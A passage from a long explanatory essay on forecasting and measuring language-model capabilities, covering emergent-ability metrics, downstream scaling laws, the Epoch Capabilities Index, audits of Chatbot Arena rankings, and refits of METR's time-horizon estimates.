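The partial-credit evidence is weaker than it looks. Two of the metrics, BLEU and ROUGE, compare the words and phrases in an output with those in a reference text. Schaeffer and colleagues showed in simulations that both can fall steeply after a slight rise in the error rate per token. Standard BLEU even gives zero to a perfect three-word answer, because the score depends on matching runs of four words. The kink in the loss doesn't depend on these metrics, so it is the better counterexample.

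Wei also mentions tasks on which performance gets worse over several model sizes and then improves sharply. Steady progress can't produce that pattern under the formula p^k, which always rises when p rises. On multiple-choice tests, though, accuracy can fall even while the probability of the correct answer rises, because accuracy also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options.

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, plotted task performance against pre-training loss instead of model size. On some tasks, performance began to rise only once loss had fallen below a threshold, even under continuous metrics. They proposed redefining an emergent ability as one that models with higher loss lack and models with lower loss have. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes this definition.

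These results count against the idea that a sharp metric explains every jump. They are less useful for forecasting, because a researcher can locate a threshold only after some model has crossed it. Du and colleagues also point out that loss depends on the training text and on how a model divides text into tokens. A threshold measured on one family of models may therefore not apply to another.

### Can small models predict the score?

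Wei's most important objection was that a smooth metric, chosen after the fact, had not let anyone predict when the sharp metric would rise. In principle, a forecaster could extrapolate the loss from small models, convert it to p, and raise p to the power k. But the last step magnifies errors. If the forecaster estimates p at 0.90, give or take 0.03, the forecast for exact match on ten tokens ranges from 25% to 48%.

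Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) traced a further difficulty with multiple-choice tests step by step in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* They ran five families of public models on twelve benchmarks and recorded the probabilities behind each answer. A model first gives the correct option a probability among all the text it could produce. The test software then discards everything except the listed options and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. Finally, it checks which option has the highest probability.

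For each question, Schaeffer and colleagues measured how closely the result at each step followed training compute. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the correlation between compute and the log probability of the correct option was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions. After rescaling, the correlation was above 0.75 for only about 40%. Converting to accuracy weakened the correlation further.

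Information is lost because the score depends on the wrong options as well as the correct one. Suppose a model gives the correct option a probability of 40% on a question with four options. It scores a point if the wrong options get 20% each, but nothing if one of them gets 50%. A forecast of accuracy therefore has to predict the probability of the strongest wrong option on every question, as well as that of the correct one. Fluctuations in the wrong options' probabilities don't cancel out in the average, because each point depends on which option has the highest probability.

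Wei and colleagues saw signs of this in 2022. On three multiple-choice tasks, the average log probabilities of the correct and incorrect options moved together as models grew, then separated at about the model size where accuracy rose.

The 2024 study also limits what the LaMDA rescoring can show. Rescaling the probabilities weakened their link with compute, and the Brier score didn't restore it because it uses the rescaled probabilities. The Brier score can make a jump look smooth without making the result easier to predict.

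### How often scores scale predictably

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, examined how often scores are predictable, using results that Gadre and colleagues had released for models of many sizes on 46 tasks. Lourie and colleagues plotted each task's score against loss on held-out text and looked for a curve that becomes a straight line after a standard transformation. They found one on 18 tasks, or 39%. On the other 28, scores got worse with scale, rose and fell, were too noisy, showed no trend, or rose sharply in an S-shape that is hard to extrapolate.

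The 39% figure applies to one set of models and tasks. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks that a second team had also used, and showed how much the trends depend on the set-up. On CommonsenseQA, scores rose and fell in the first team's data and followed a clean trend in the second's. The first team had used fewer answer choices, among other differences. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, seemed to have no trend in the second team's data only because those models covered too narrow a range of loss.

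The results also depended on the text used to measure loss. On one reading-comprehension task, models trained on a dataset called RedPajama seemed to improve faster than models trained on another, C4. When Lourie and colleagues measured loss on computer code instead of web text, the order reversed. They did all of this without training a model. For the second team's models, they calculated the missing losses by running 200 public checkpoints on the web text, and one pass took about ten minutes. They also excluded the SIQA task, because the version of the test software that the first team had used in at least some runs had wrong answers in its key.

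New training runs give a more optimistic picture. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, ran 130 experiments at Apple with models of up to 17 billion parameters. They fitted accuracy Q directly to training compute C:

−log Q = A/C^α

Here A and α are constants for each benchmark, and on multiple-choice tests Q is rescaled so that guessing counts as zero. This is the curve derived above for exact match, with compute in place of model size and answer length absorbed into A. Krajewski and colleagues fitted it to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and used it to predict the results of runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error across twelve benchmarks was 2 percentage points, and the largest was 5.6 points, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They also report that direct prediction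 was more accurate than the two-step route through loss, because each step adds its own error.

Before fitting the formula, however, they dropped every run that scored less than 5 points above chance, because such low scores were noisy. The formula can therefore forecast how an ability will grow once it is visible, but it is of little use in the case that concerned Wei, where every available model is still at chance. Dropping these runs also helps to explain how the study's results fit with the 39%, because a task on which most models are near chance contributes few runs to this study and shows no clear trend in the other analysis.

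A smooth metric may still help in that harder case if it measures progress on the right text. A model that can't yet solve a problem may still predict the crucial steps in a worked solution. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) gave models complete worked solutions and recorded how well they predicted each next token. They used these predictions to calculate 80 measures, such as how often the model's first guess matched a rare token in the solution.

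They then tried to rank 18 models on six hard benchmarks. They chose the combination of measures using four benchmarks and tested it on the other two, repeating this for every possible held-out pair. The average rank correlation with real scores was 0.81, compared with 0.54 for a single measure chosen the same way and 0.36 for loss on ordinary web text. Choosing the combination before testing it on the held-out benchmarks avoids the problem of picking a smooth metric afterwards. However, some models appeared in both steps, so this tests generalization to new tasks more strictly than generalization to new models.

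Patel and colleagues report that their forecasts during training predict accuracy at 18 times the compute with about half the error of existing methods. This partly answers Wei's challenge. They used a measure designed for the task, and generic loss performed much worse. Other researchers have tried to predict abilities from the pooled scores of many public models.

The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* still presents the dispute mainly as it stood in 2023, contrasting sharp metrics with smooth, predictable ones. Later work supports the claim of smoothness for many tasks, but supports the claim of predictability only under particular conditions.

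### What happens inside the model

Most published curves show one training run at each model size. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small models hundreds of times, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data. In one task, models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and were then tested on 40-digit numbers. At many model sizes, the runs fell into two groups, one in which models had mostly learned to handle longer numbers and one in which they had mostly failed.

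The share of successful runs increased gradually as the models grew, but the most common result jumped once successes outnumbered failures. If 40% of runs succeed at one size and 60% at the next, a researcher who trains one model at each size has a good chance of seeing a sudden new ability. With other seeds, the same experiment can show a steady trend or a decline.

Zhao and colleagues checked whether exact-match scoring had created the two groups. They replaced it with a continuous measure, the largest loss on any token of the answer, and the groups remained. This is strong evidence that the metric doesn't explain every jump. It also counts against the idea that models can't learn an ability below the size at which it is first observed, since some smaller models had already learned it.

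Training large models hundreds of times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues approximated it with two small public models from the Qwen family. They erased part of each model's upper layers, then retrained it 80 times on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. When MMLU questions made up 10% of the mixture, the 0.5-billion-parameter model scored either near 0% or at least 25% (the level of guessing), while the 1.5-billion-parameter model consistently scored about 25% or more. In the runs near 0%, the model had failed to learn the multiple-choice format, so this experiment measures the ability to answer in the required form much more than it measures knowledge.

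In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for sudden changes in ability during training. They used Pythia, a set of public models with checkpoints saved throughout training, and studied five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds each. In one task, the model had to continue a repeated string of digits. The probability of the correct next digit stayed very low for much of training, then rose sharply between one checkpoint and the next. This rise came at different times for different seeds, and earlier on average in larger models. Every model with 160 million or 410 million parameters learned the task, but some of the smallest models never did.

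Since the answer is a single token, p^k can't explain the leap. But the leap could still be an effect of measuring probability, which can stay near zero while its logarithm improves steadily. Baherwani and colleagues have better evidence from an intervention on the model's attention patterns, which determine which earlier tokens it uses to predict the next one. They took the patterns from the checkpoint just after the leap and inserted them into the checkpoint just before it, leaving the rest of the earlier model unchanged. With patterns from 16 of the model's attention units, the earlier checkpoint recovered most of the missing performance.

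This finding ties the new ability to a specific change in the network, which rescoring outputs could not have done. However, the tasks were simple and the models were far smaller than those in the 2022 examples. The work also examined sudden change during training, whereas Wei and colleagues compared finished models of different sizes. Baherwani and colleagues did not need to train their own language models because the Pythia developers had released ten seeds at each size and 154 checkpoints from every run.

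## Fitting models to public scores and leaderboard votes

Few developers release as many checkpoints as Pythia's developers did. A typical family of public models has three to five sizes, too few to show the shape of a scaling curve. But there are now hundreds of open models, and many have scores on the same benchmarks. Researchers can use those scores for some analyses that would otherwise require training a set of models.

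### Scores in place of training runs

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) built such a table in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*. It covered 77 base models from 21 families and eight benchmarks, including MMLU, GSM8K (mathematics problems) and HumanEval (programming). Base models haven't had the further training that turns a model into an assistant.

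Training compute isn't a common scale for comparing models from different families, because a family trained on better data gets more ability from the same compute. Ruan and colleagues assumed that a few underlying abilities determine every score, and that families differ only in how efficiently they turn compute into those abilities.

They first used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation among the models, then a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures the most remaining variation, and so on. The first component explained about 80% of the variation and was close to an average of all the benchmarks. The second gave most weight to mathematics and coding, and the third to programming. Together, the three explained about 97%.

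The next step relates each component S to training compute C within a family:

S ≈ θ log C + ν

Each family has its own θ and ν. For the first component, R² (the share of variation that the line explains) was above 0.9 within each family. Finally, they predicted accuracy Y on a harder task from the three components:

ln(Y/(1 − Y)) = β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃ + α

The coefficients in this equation are the same for every family, so all the models contribute to one curve.

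Ruan and colleagues tested the method by fitting it to the 47 models that had used no more training compute than the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, then predicting the other 30. Four of the tasks came from Wei and colleagues' list of emergent abilities: three-digit subtraction, two-digit multiplication, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. With so many models, the apparent jumps became steep but smooth curves. The fit to the weaker models predicted where the stronger models' scores would rise, and predictions based on the components had much smaller errors than those based on training compute. For the two arithmetic tasks, many models in the original fitting set had nearly perfect scores, so the researchers lowered the compute cutoff to a quarter of its original value and removed GSM8K from the predictors.

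They also published their fitted equations in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models, including the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The equations predicted the new models' results well. This test is stronger evidence than the first because nobody could have adjusted the method to suit models that didn't exist yet.

A third test predicted GPT-4's performance as an agent from a fit to weaker models only. The prediction was accurate, but the held-out set contained only GPT-4 and Claude 2 on one agent benchmark and only GPT-4 on the other.

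In all these tests, the prediction for a strong model used that model's own scores on the simpler benchmarks. The method can therefore save the cost of running a difficult benchmark on a finished model. To forecast a model that nobody has trained, an analyst would also have to predict its components from compute, and that relation holds only within a model family.

### One scale for many benchmarks

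Principal component analysis needs a nearly complete table, and Ruan and colleagues had to fill in less than 1% of theirs. Over longer periods most of the table is empty, because nobody runs new models on tests that every model now passes, or old models on tests they would all fail. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, only 19% of the possible entries. Its method is the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI keeps up to date. Google DeepMind, whose models appear in the index, funded the work and employs two of the five authors.

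They estimate the ability C of every model and the difficulty D of every benchmark together:

score = 1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

This is the logistic model of ability minus difficulty, with a slope α for each benchmark. A benchmark with a steep slope has questions of similar difficulty, so scores on it rise quickly once models reach that level. Ho and colleagues fit the model by least squares, which takes a few seconds. Adding the same number to every C and D would not change the predicted scores, so they set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an old common-sense test, to 0. They also set its slope to 1.

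On this scale, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 has an ability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The formula predicts that they would score 83% and 93% on WinoGrande. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 2.5 and a slope of 4, it would predict 3% and 65%. Two models that share no benchmark can still be compared if other models have taken both sets of tests, because those models' scores show how much harder one set is than the other.

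The public version of Epoch AI's index uses different units, chosen so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150 (*Frontier Lag*, 2026). The index uses 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

### The pace of progress

Ho and colleagues found that the best models had improved by about 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The ten best models were within about 0.2 units of one another, so the leading laboratories were probably only months apart.

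They also estimated that the compute needed to reach a given ability falls by a factor of about six each year. This estimate depends on how much ability a model family gains from extra compute, which they could measure only for three generations of Llama models. The first two generations imply a factor of four or five, and the third implies twenty. Across all three, the plausible range is 1 to 50.

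Their most discussed result is about acceleration. They fitted two straight lines to the record of the best models, joined at whichever date fitted best. That date was April 2024, when progress rose from 0.35 units a year to 0.69. This 1.95-fold increase was just short of the doubling they had set as their threshold. On simulated histories with no acceleration, the same procedure gave a false alarm 38% of the time on average, and up to 54% under some conditions, so the break in the trend was weak evidence by itself.

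Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several kinds of curve to four capability metrics and compared how well each curve predicted data left out of the fit. Three of the four metrics showed strong evidence of acceleration. Epoch AI attributes this to reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering.

The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that modelling assumptions determine the distances on the index, as they do with IQ. Squaring every ability score, for example, would keep all the models in the same order but turn steady progress into acceleration. The logistic formula rules out such a change only if it correctly describes how scores depend on ability. The essay also suggests that a shared flaw in measurement could explain why the index and METR's time horizon both showed faster progress from 2024.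 METR is a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and its time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes in half of its attempts. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) write in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that the index can combine many benchmarks because it isn't tied to an outside quantity such as time, but that this makes it harder to interpret.

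Anthropic has its own version of the index. According to a reference page titled *Epoch AI*, it covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and its scores aren't comparable with the public ones. METR used this version in an assessment of Anthropic dated 5 November 2026. According to the website Globaia, METR estimated that progress at the company had about doubled and said that the public has to rely on METR's judgment more than would be ideal. Outsiders can refit the public index in seconds, but they can't check a trend that depends on private benchmarks.

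### Weaknesses of the score table

Epoch AI itself ran some of the tests behind the index, under consistent conditions, and took the rest of the results from other sources. Those sources often gave different models different prompts, tools or amounts of computing time, which makes differences in set-up look like differences in ability.

Contamination, which happens when test questions get into a model's training data, is harder to detect when it is widespread. If one model has seen the answers to one benchmark, its score there will be well above the fitted curve, and an analyst may notice. But if most new models have seen most of the popular benchmarks, all their scores rise together and the formula still fits, so the index overstates the rate of progress.

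The empty entries aren't a random sample either. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* acknowledges that smaller models have less coverage because its staff prioritize testing the leading ones. Ho and colleagues think they have overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because almost every model tested so far has scored near zero on them.

Firms also decide which scores to publish. If a firm runs ten tests and reports only the best six, its ability estimate will be too high, because the fit treats the other four as tests that were never run. CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro found a much longer lag than the developer's own table implied, which shows how much the choice of tests can matter.

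Even with perfect data, one number can't fully describe a model. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula explained 81% of the variation on average. Its errors followed a pattern, with Claude models doing better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on GeoBench, which uses images, while Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench.

Outside researchers have started to modify the method. *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* adds nine levels of human test-taker, from the average person to committees of experts, and fits models with several abilities as well as with one. The original method uses average scores, so splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight. *FrontierCS 2* (2026), a benchmark of computer science research, avoids this by fitting a similar model to the results of individual runs, including how far each run finished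 above or below a human reference solution.

### From votes to ratings

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, ranks models by public vote. A visitor types a prompt, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor picks the better answer or declares a tie. Researchers at Berkeley and other universities launched it in 2023, and within two years it had collected about three million votes.

A simple win rate would favour models that happened to meet weak opponents. Arena uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model a strength β and sets the chance that model i beats model j at

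P(i beats j) = 1/(1 + e^(−(βᵢ − βⱼ)))

This is the same logistic curve, with the opponent's strength in place of a question's difficulty. Fitting the model means finding the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. Arena then multiplies the strengths by 400/ln 10, or about 174, so that a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one.

Suppose model A wins 60 of 100 votes against model B. A's odds of winning are 1.5 to 1, the difference in β is ln 1.5, or 0.41, and A leads by 70 points. With only 100 votes, the 95% confidence interval for that lead runs from about 1 to 140 points. If B beats C at the same odds, A's predicted odds against C are 2.25 to 1, a 69% chance of winning, even if voters have never compared A and C directly. This prediction can be wrong when visitors' prompts change over time, because a retired model has votes only on the older kinds of prompts.

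### The Leaderboard Illusion

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, audited Chatbot Arena using records of about two million votes, covering 243 public models from 42 developers. They concluded that the rules had favoured a few large firms.

The operators appear to remove votes on unreleased models before sharing the data, so the central finding could not have come from the published votes. Singh and colleagues instead wrote a program that visited the site about 150 times a day from January to March 2025 and prompted the anonymous models to identify themselves. They identified 64 private models from the responses. Meta had 27 on the main leaderboard shortly before it released Llama 4, Google had 10 and Amazon had 7. Meta's total was 43 including those on the image leaderboard. The attributions depend on the models' responses naming the correct makers, and another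 14 models remained unidentified.

Arena published scores only for models that became publicly available. A firm could therefore test many versions, release the one with the highest score and leave the other scores unpublished.

Singh and colleagues also found unequal access to data:

- Google's models had taken part in enough votes to receive an estimated 19.2% of all the data, and OpenAI's 20.4%.
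- On its busiest day, one Google model appeared in 34% of the sampled votes, while the startup Reka never got above 3.3%. The daily samples were small, and OpenAI's peak of 34% comes from just 100 votes.
- The operators listed 47 models as retired, but 205 had almost stopped appearing.

Training on such data can improve a model's performance on Arena prompts. Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's final training from zero to 70%. Its win rate against a Llama model rose from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 Arena prompts with responses judged by an AI, while its MMLU score fell slightly.

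Many of the authors work at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. They disclose this, and say they began the study when they noticed that one of Cohere's open models appeared less often than proprietary ones. The other authors are at universities and the non-profit Allen Institute for AI. Cohere's interest is a reason to check the numbers, and some can be checked with a short calculation.

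### Why the best of k variants scores too high

A measured rating is the model's true rating plus an error from the limited number of votes. Suppose the error is equally likely to be +10 or −10 points. If a firm tests one model, the average error is zero. If it tests two identical copies and publishes the higher score, the published score's error is −10 only when both copies have an error of −10. This happens a quarter of the time, so the average error is ¾ × 10 − ¼ × 10 = +5 points. With three copies, it is +7.5.

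The same holds for any distribution of errors. If each variant scores x or less with probability F(x), and their errors are independent, then all k variants score x or less with probability F(x)^k. This is smaller than F(x) whenever F(x) is between 0 and 1, so the best of k is more likely than a single variant to score above x.

The size of the effect on Arena depends on the number of votes. With n votes between evenly matched models, the standard error σ of β is 2/√n, or about 347/√n points. At 3,000 votes that is 6.3 points. For 50 identical variants, Singh and colleagues use the formula σ√(2 ln k) and get an advantage of 17.7 points. This is an upper limit, and the exact average for the best of 50 normally distributed errors is 2.25σ, or 14 points.

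Real variants also differ in quality. Singh and colleagues consider a case where true ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points. The table gives exact averages for both cases at 3,000 votes each.

| Variants tested | Gain if identical | Gain if true ratings vary by 20 | Part of that gain due to luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 12 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 32 | 3 |
| 27 | 13 | 42 | 4 |
| 50 | 14 | 47 | 4 |

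When variants differ this much, most of the gain is real, because the firm has found a version that Arena's voters prefer. New votes after release will remove the 4 points of luck but leave the rest. A rival that submits one typical model doesn't get this benefit, so the ranking partly reflects how many versions each firm tried. The 20-point spread is an assumption, and nobody outside the firms knows the true figure.

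Singh and colleagues also tested this on the site. Two identical copies of a Cohere model scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so the 17-point difference is consistent with chance. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

The Epoch index has a version of the same problem. *Frontier Lag* notes that the index uses each model's highest score on a benchmark across different settings, so models tested under more settings have more chances of a lucky result.

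### The operators' reply and later changes

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputed several of the claims. Its simulation gave an advantage of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, close to the 14 points calculated above for identical variants, and the advantage shrank towards zero as new votes arrived. A separate note from the operators, *Feedback on Figure 7*, objected to a chart showing a gain of 100 points from 20 variants, because the result depended almost entirely on how much the simulated models varied. The revised paper gives about 50 points for 20 variants, but a summary box still gives about 100 for ten.

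The note also argues that real differences between variants aren't a problem, since a benchmark is supposed to help developers find their best model. This fairly defends the score as a description of the released model, but it doesn't address the comparison between a firm that tested 27 versions and one that tested only one.

LMArena replied that any developer could submit several variants and that its testing policy had been public since March 2024. It said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI. Singh and colleagues had found no private models from academic laboratories, and suspected that many developers didn't know private testing was available.

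Part of the dispute was about definitions. LMArena said open models made up 40.9% of the leaderboard's data, not 8.8%, but the lower figure covers only fully open-source models. Singh and colleagues give a further 29.7% for models with open weights but more restrictive licences, which brings their total to about 39%, close to LMArena's figure.

Before the paper came out, LMArena said in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced that the Llama 4 model Meta had submitted was a version customized for human preference, and that Meta should have made this clearer. LMArena released more than 2,000 of the votes for public review and added the public version of the model to the site.

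Arena's current rules, published in *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, date from 30 April 2026. If a model was tested anonymously, its score is now preliminary until enough new votes arrive after release. A developer that gives Arena early access for a launch must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. Arena also keeps a public list of retired models and a log of changes to its method.

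These rules deal with the part of the advantage that comes from luck. Singh and colleagues mainly recommended publishing the score of every variant and limiting how many each firm can test, for example to three at a time. Arena has adopted neither recommendation. Developers can still test several variants, see the results privately and withdraw a model before its rating has settled.

### How few votes decide the top rank

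Some of the vote data is public, so outsiders can also test how much a ranking depends on individual votes. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the leader. Trying every set would take too long, so they estimated each vote's effect on the gap between two models' scores, removed the most influential votes and refitted the Bradley–Terry model exactly. This takes less than three minutes on a laptop. The exact refit proves that removing those votes changes the ranking, though a smaller set may exist.

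| Dataset | Votes or games removed to change the leader | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | 17 of 109,892 | 0.016% |
| Vision Arena | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Search Arena | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench, human judges | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

Removing three votes was enough to change which models were in Chatbot Arena's top five.

The two decisive votes were both losses by one version of GPT-4, to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Upsets have the most influence because a vote's effect on a model's rating is proportional to the gap between the result and the model's predicted chance of winning. A loss to an opponent the model should beat 95% of the time lowers its rating almost twice as much as a loss to an equally rated opponent.

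Two votes out of 57,477 can change the leader only if the top two models are almost tied, and here they were two versions of GPT-4. The result is a good reason to ignore which model is first when the gap is that small, but it doesn't show that the whole ranking is unreliable. Arena also publishes ranks that account for confidence intervals, which should keep readers from making too much of some small gaps. Even with those ranks, Huang and colleagues found leaderboards where one model was alone in first place until they removed a small fraction of the votes.

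They suggest that MT-bench is more stable because experts judged answers to 80 carefully designed questions. It also compares only six models, which may leave wider gaps between them.

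## Refitting METR's time-horizon data

METR has released more for outsiders to work with than Arena or the builders of capability indices. It publishes its analysis code and the outcomes of the individual runs behind its time-horizon chart, so anyone can repeat the whole calculation and change one step at a time. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Ruiqi Zhao (2026) counted 41,629 runs on 170 tasks in the first release and 24,008 runs on 228 tasks in the second. The chart is worth checking because people act on it. Nguyen and Fithian credit it with helping to start the campaign to slow AI development.

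### From runs to a horizon

Thomas Kwa, Ben West and colleagues at METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). They wanted a score in familiar units, so they measured a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to tasks that take a skilled person two hours, not to how long the AI works. AI models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they can complete.

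METR's current suite has 66 very short software tasks, 157 longer ones in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, and five in research engineering. The shortest take a person about a second, and none takes more than 30 hours. METR pays professionals to do the tasks, times them, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of one hour and four hours average to two hours. For 29% of the tasks, it has no usable times and relies on an expert's estimate.

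Each AI model attempts each task several times, usually six to eight, and a program marks every attempt as a pass or a fail. METR then fits a logistic curve to each model's results. It has the same form as the model of ability minus difficulty, with the logarithm of human time as the difficulty:

p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t. The fit finds h, the 50% horizon, and β, which sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Solving for t gives the horizon at any other success rate:

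t = h(1/p − 1)^(1/β)

For 80% this is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which METR added to the chart in February 2026, has an h of about 12 hours, and METR's figures for it imply a β of about 0.6. Its 80% horizon is therefore 12 × (1/4)^(1/0.6) hours, or about 70 minutes. The same curve gives Opus 4.6 an 82% chance on a one-hour task and a 40% chance on a 24-hour task. With the same 50% horizon but a β of 1, its 80% horizon would be 3 hours.

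Some tasks are near-copies of each other, so METR groups the tasks into about 80 families and weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size. A family of 16 tasks then counts as much as four unrelated ones. The confidence intervals come from a bootstrap that resamples families, then tasks, then attempts.

The last step is to fit a straight line to the logarithms of the models' horizons against their release dates. The 2025 paper estimated the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and found that the frontier horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or grown 3.3-fold a year. METR (2026) enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31.

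### The regularization mistake

Until 3 March 2026, METR's code penalized large values of β when it fitted h and β to the runs. Statisticians often add such a penalty, called regularization, to keep a fit from following noise. Here there was no good reason to pull the slopes towards zero, and the penalty made every curve slightly too flat.

The mistake flattened the fitted curves, which overstated the 50% horizons of recent, stronger models and understated those of early, weaker ones. A strong model passes most of the suite, so its data determine the curve where success rates are high, and a flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length. A weak model's data determine the curve where success rates are low, and a flatter curve reaches 50% at a shorter task length. The mistake also lowered most 80% horizons.

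Alexander Barry, a statistician who works with METR, explained the correction in a March 2026 research note for METR. The correction lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 20%, which is about a third of a doubling, or two months of progress at the long-run rate. Barry does not name the person who noticed the mistake in his note, and neither does METR in the update log on *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The code was public, so an outsider could have found the mistake.

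### How far one horizon can move

Barry then tested other choices that seemed as reasonable as METR's. He focused on Opus 4.6, which had the longest horizon at the time, so the tasks constrained it least.

AI models occasionally fail trivial tasks, which distorts the fit. A steep logistic curve predicts almost certain success on a one-minute task, so a few failures there flatten the fitted curve and push its 50% point towards longer tasks. When Barry changed all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record had improved.

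Barry tried about ten other ways of fitting the success curve. Some allowed a small failure rate on every task, some had thicker tails, and some assumed no formula. For Opus 4.6, these methods changed the 50% horizon by a factor of up to about 1.5 and the 80% horizon by a factor of up to about 2. To compare the methods, he left out one task family at a time and predicted its results from the rest. A logistic curve with a single slope for all AI models predicted best, which suggests that the data are too sparse to estimate a separate slope for each model.

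About 15% of the tasks are public, so a model could have seen them in training. For most models, excluding these tasks changes the 50% horizon by 5% to 10%. For Opus 4.6, it cuts the horizon by 40%, almost entirely because the model scored high on the five research-engineering tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and Barry found no sign that the model had memorized them. He takes the drop as evidence of how much a few tasks can affect the estimate.

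The human times are also noisy. Barry estimates that 80% of single human attempts are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. Many of the longest recorded times are probably too long by chance, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models. He estimated the effect by adding more noise to the times, measuring how much the horizons rose, and extrapolating back to zero noise. Zhao points out that this method assumes a recorded time is the true time plus an error. If the true time is instead the recorded time plus an error, as it can be when experts assign round estimates, adding noise still raises horizons in the same way, but extrapolating back corrects too much.

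The table gives Opus 4.6's horizons under several of these changes. A few entries are worked back from the percentage changes that Barry reports.

| Analysis | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| METR's corrected method | 12 h | 1 h 10 min |
| Successes on all tasks under 15 minutes | 9 h | over 2 h |
| One slope for all AI models | 8 h 20 min | 1 h 35 min |
| Adjusted for noisy human times | 7 h 38 min | 1 h 16 min |
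| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min | 50 min |
| Private tasks, adjusted for noise | 5 h 20 min | 1 h 1 min |

Every change in the table lowers the 50% horizon by at least a quarter. The lower estimates still lie within METR's 95% interval for the model, which *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives as 5.3 to 66 hours. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally.

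*You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that such wide intervals can't separate models whose abilities plainly differ, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Kwa partly answered this in a January 2026 note for METR. AI models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks, so comparing two of them is somewhat more precise than their separate intervals suggest. But he also wrote that he had no idea whether Claude Opus 4.5's true horizon was 3.5 hours or 6.5, and that small differences between neighbouring models mean little.

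### The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

METR's formula assumes that a task's difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a human needs to complete it. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, tested this assumption on 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They replaced the logarithm with a flexible curve that never falls as human time increases, and used the same curve for every model. In a second version, they also gave each task its own difficulty, so that tasks of equal length could differ in difficulty.

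In both versions, difficulty hardly rises between task lengths of 2 and 30 minutes and rises in a nearly straight line elsewhere. A model whose horizon grows from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both increases are tenfold and cover the same distance on METR's chart.

They compared the fits on held-out families, using 12 combinations of scoring rule and task weighting. Both versions scored better than the single-slope logistic curve on all 12, and that curve scored better than METR's original method on 11. Most of the gain came from GPT-4-era models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest models the three curves nearly coincide, so this refit provides little evidence about whether today's frontier horizon estimates are too high.

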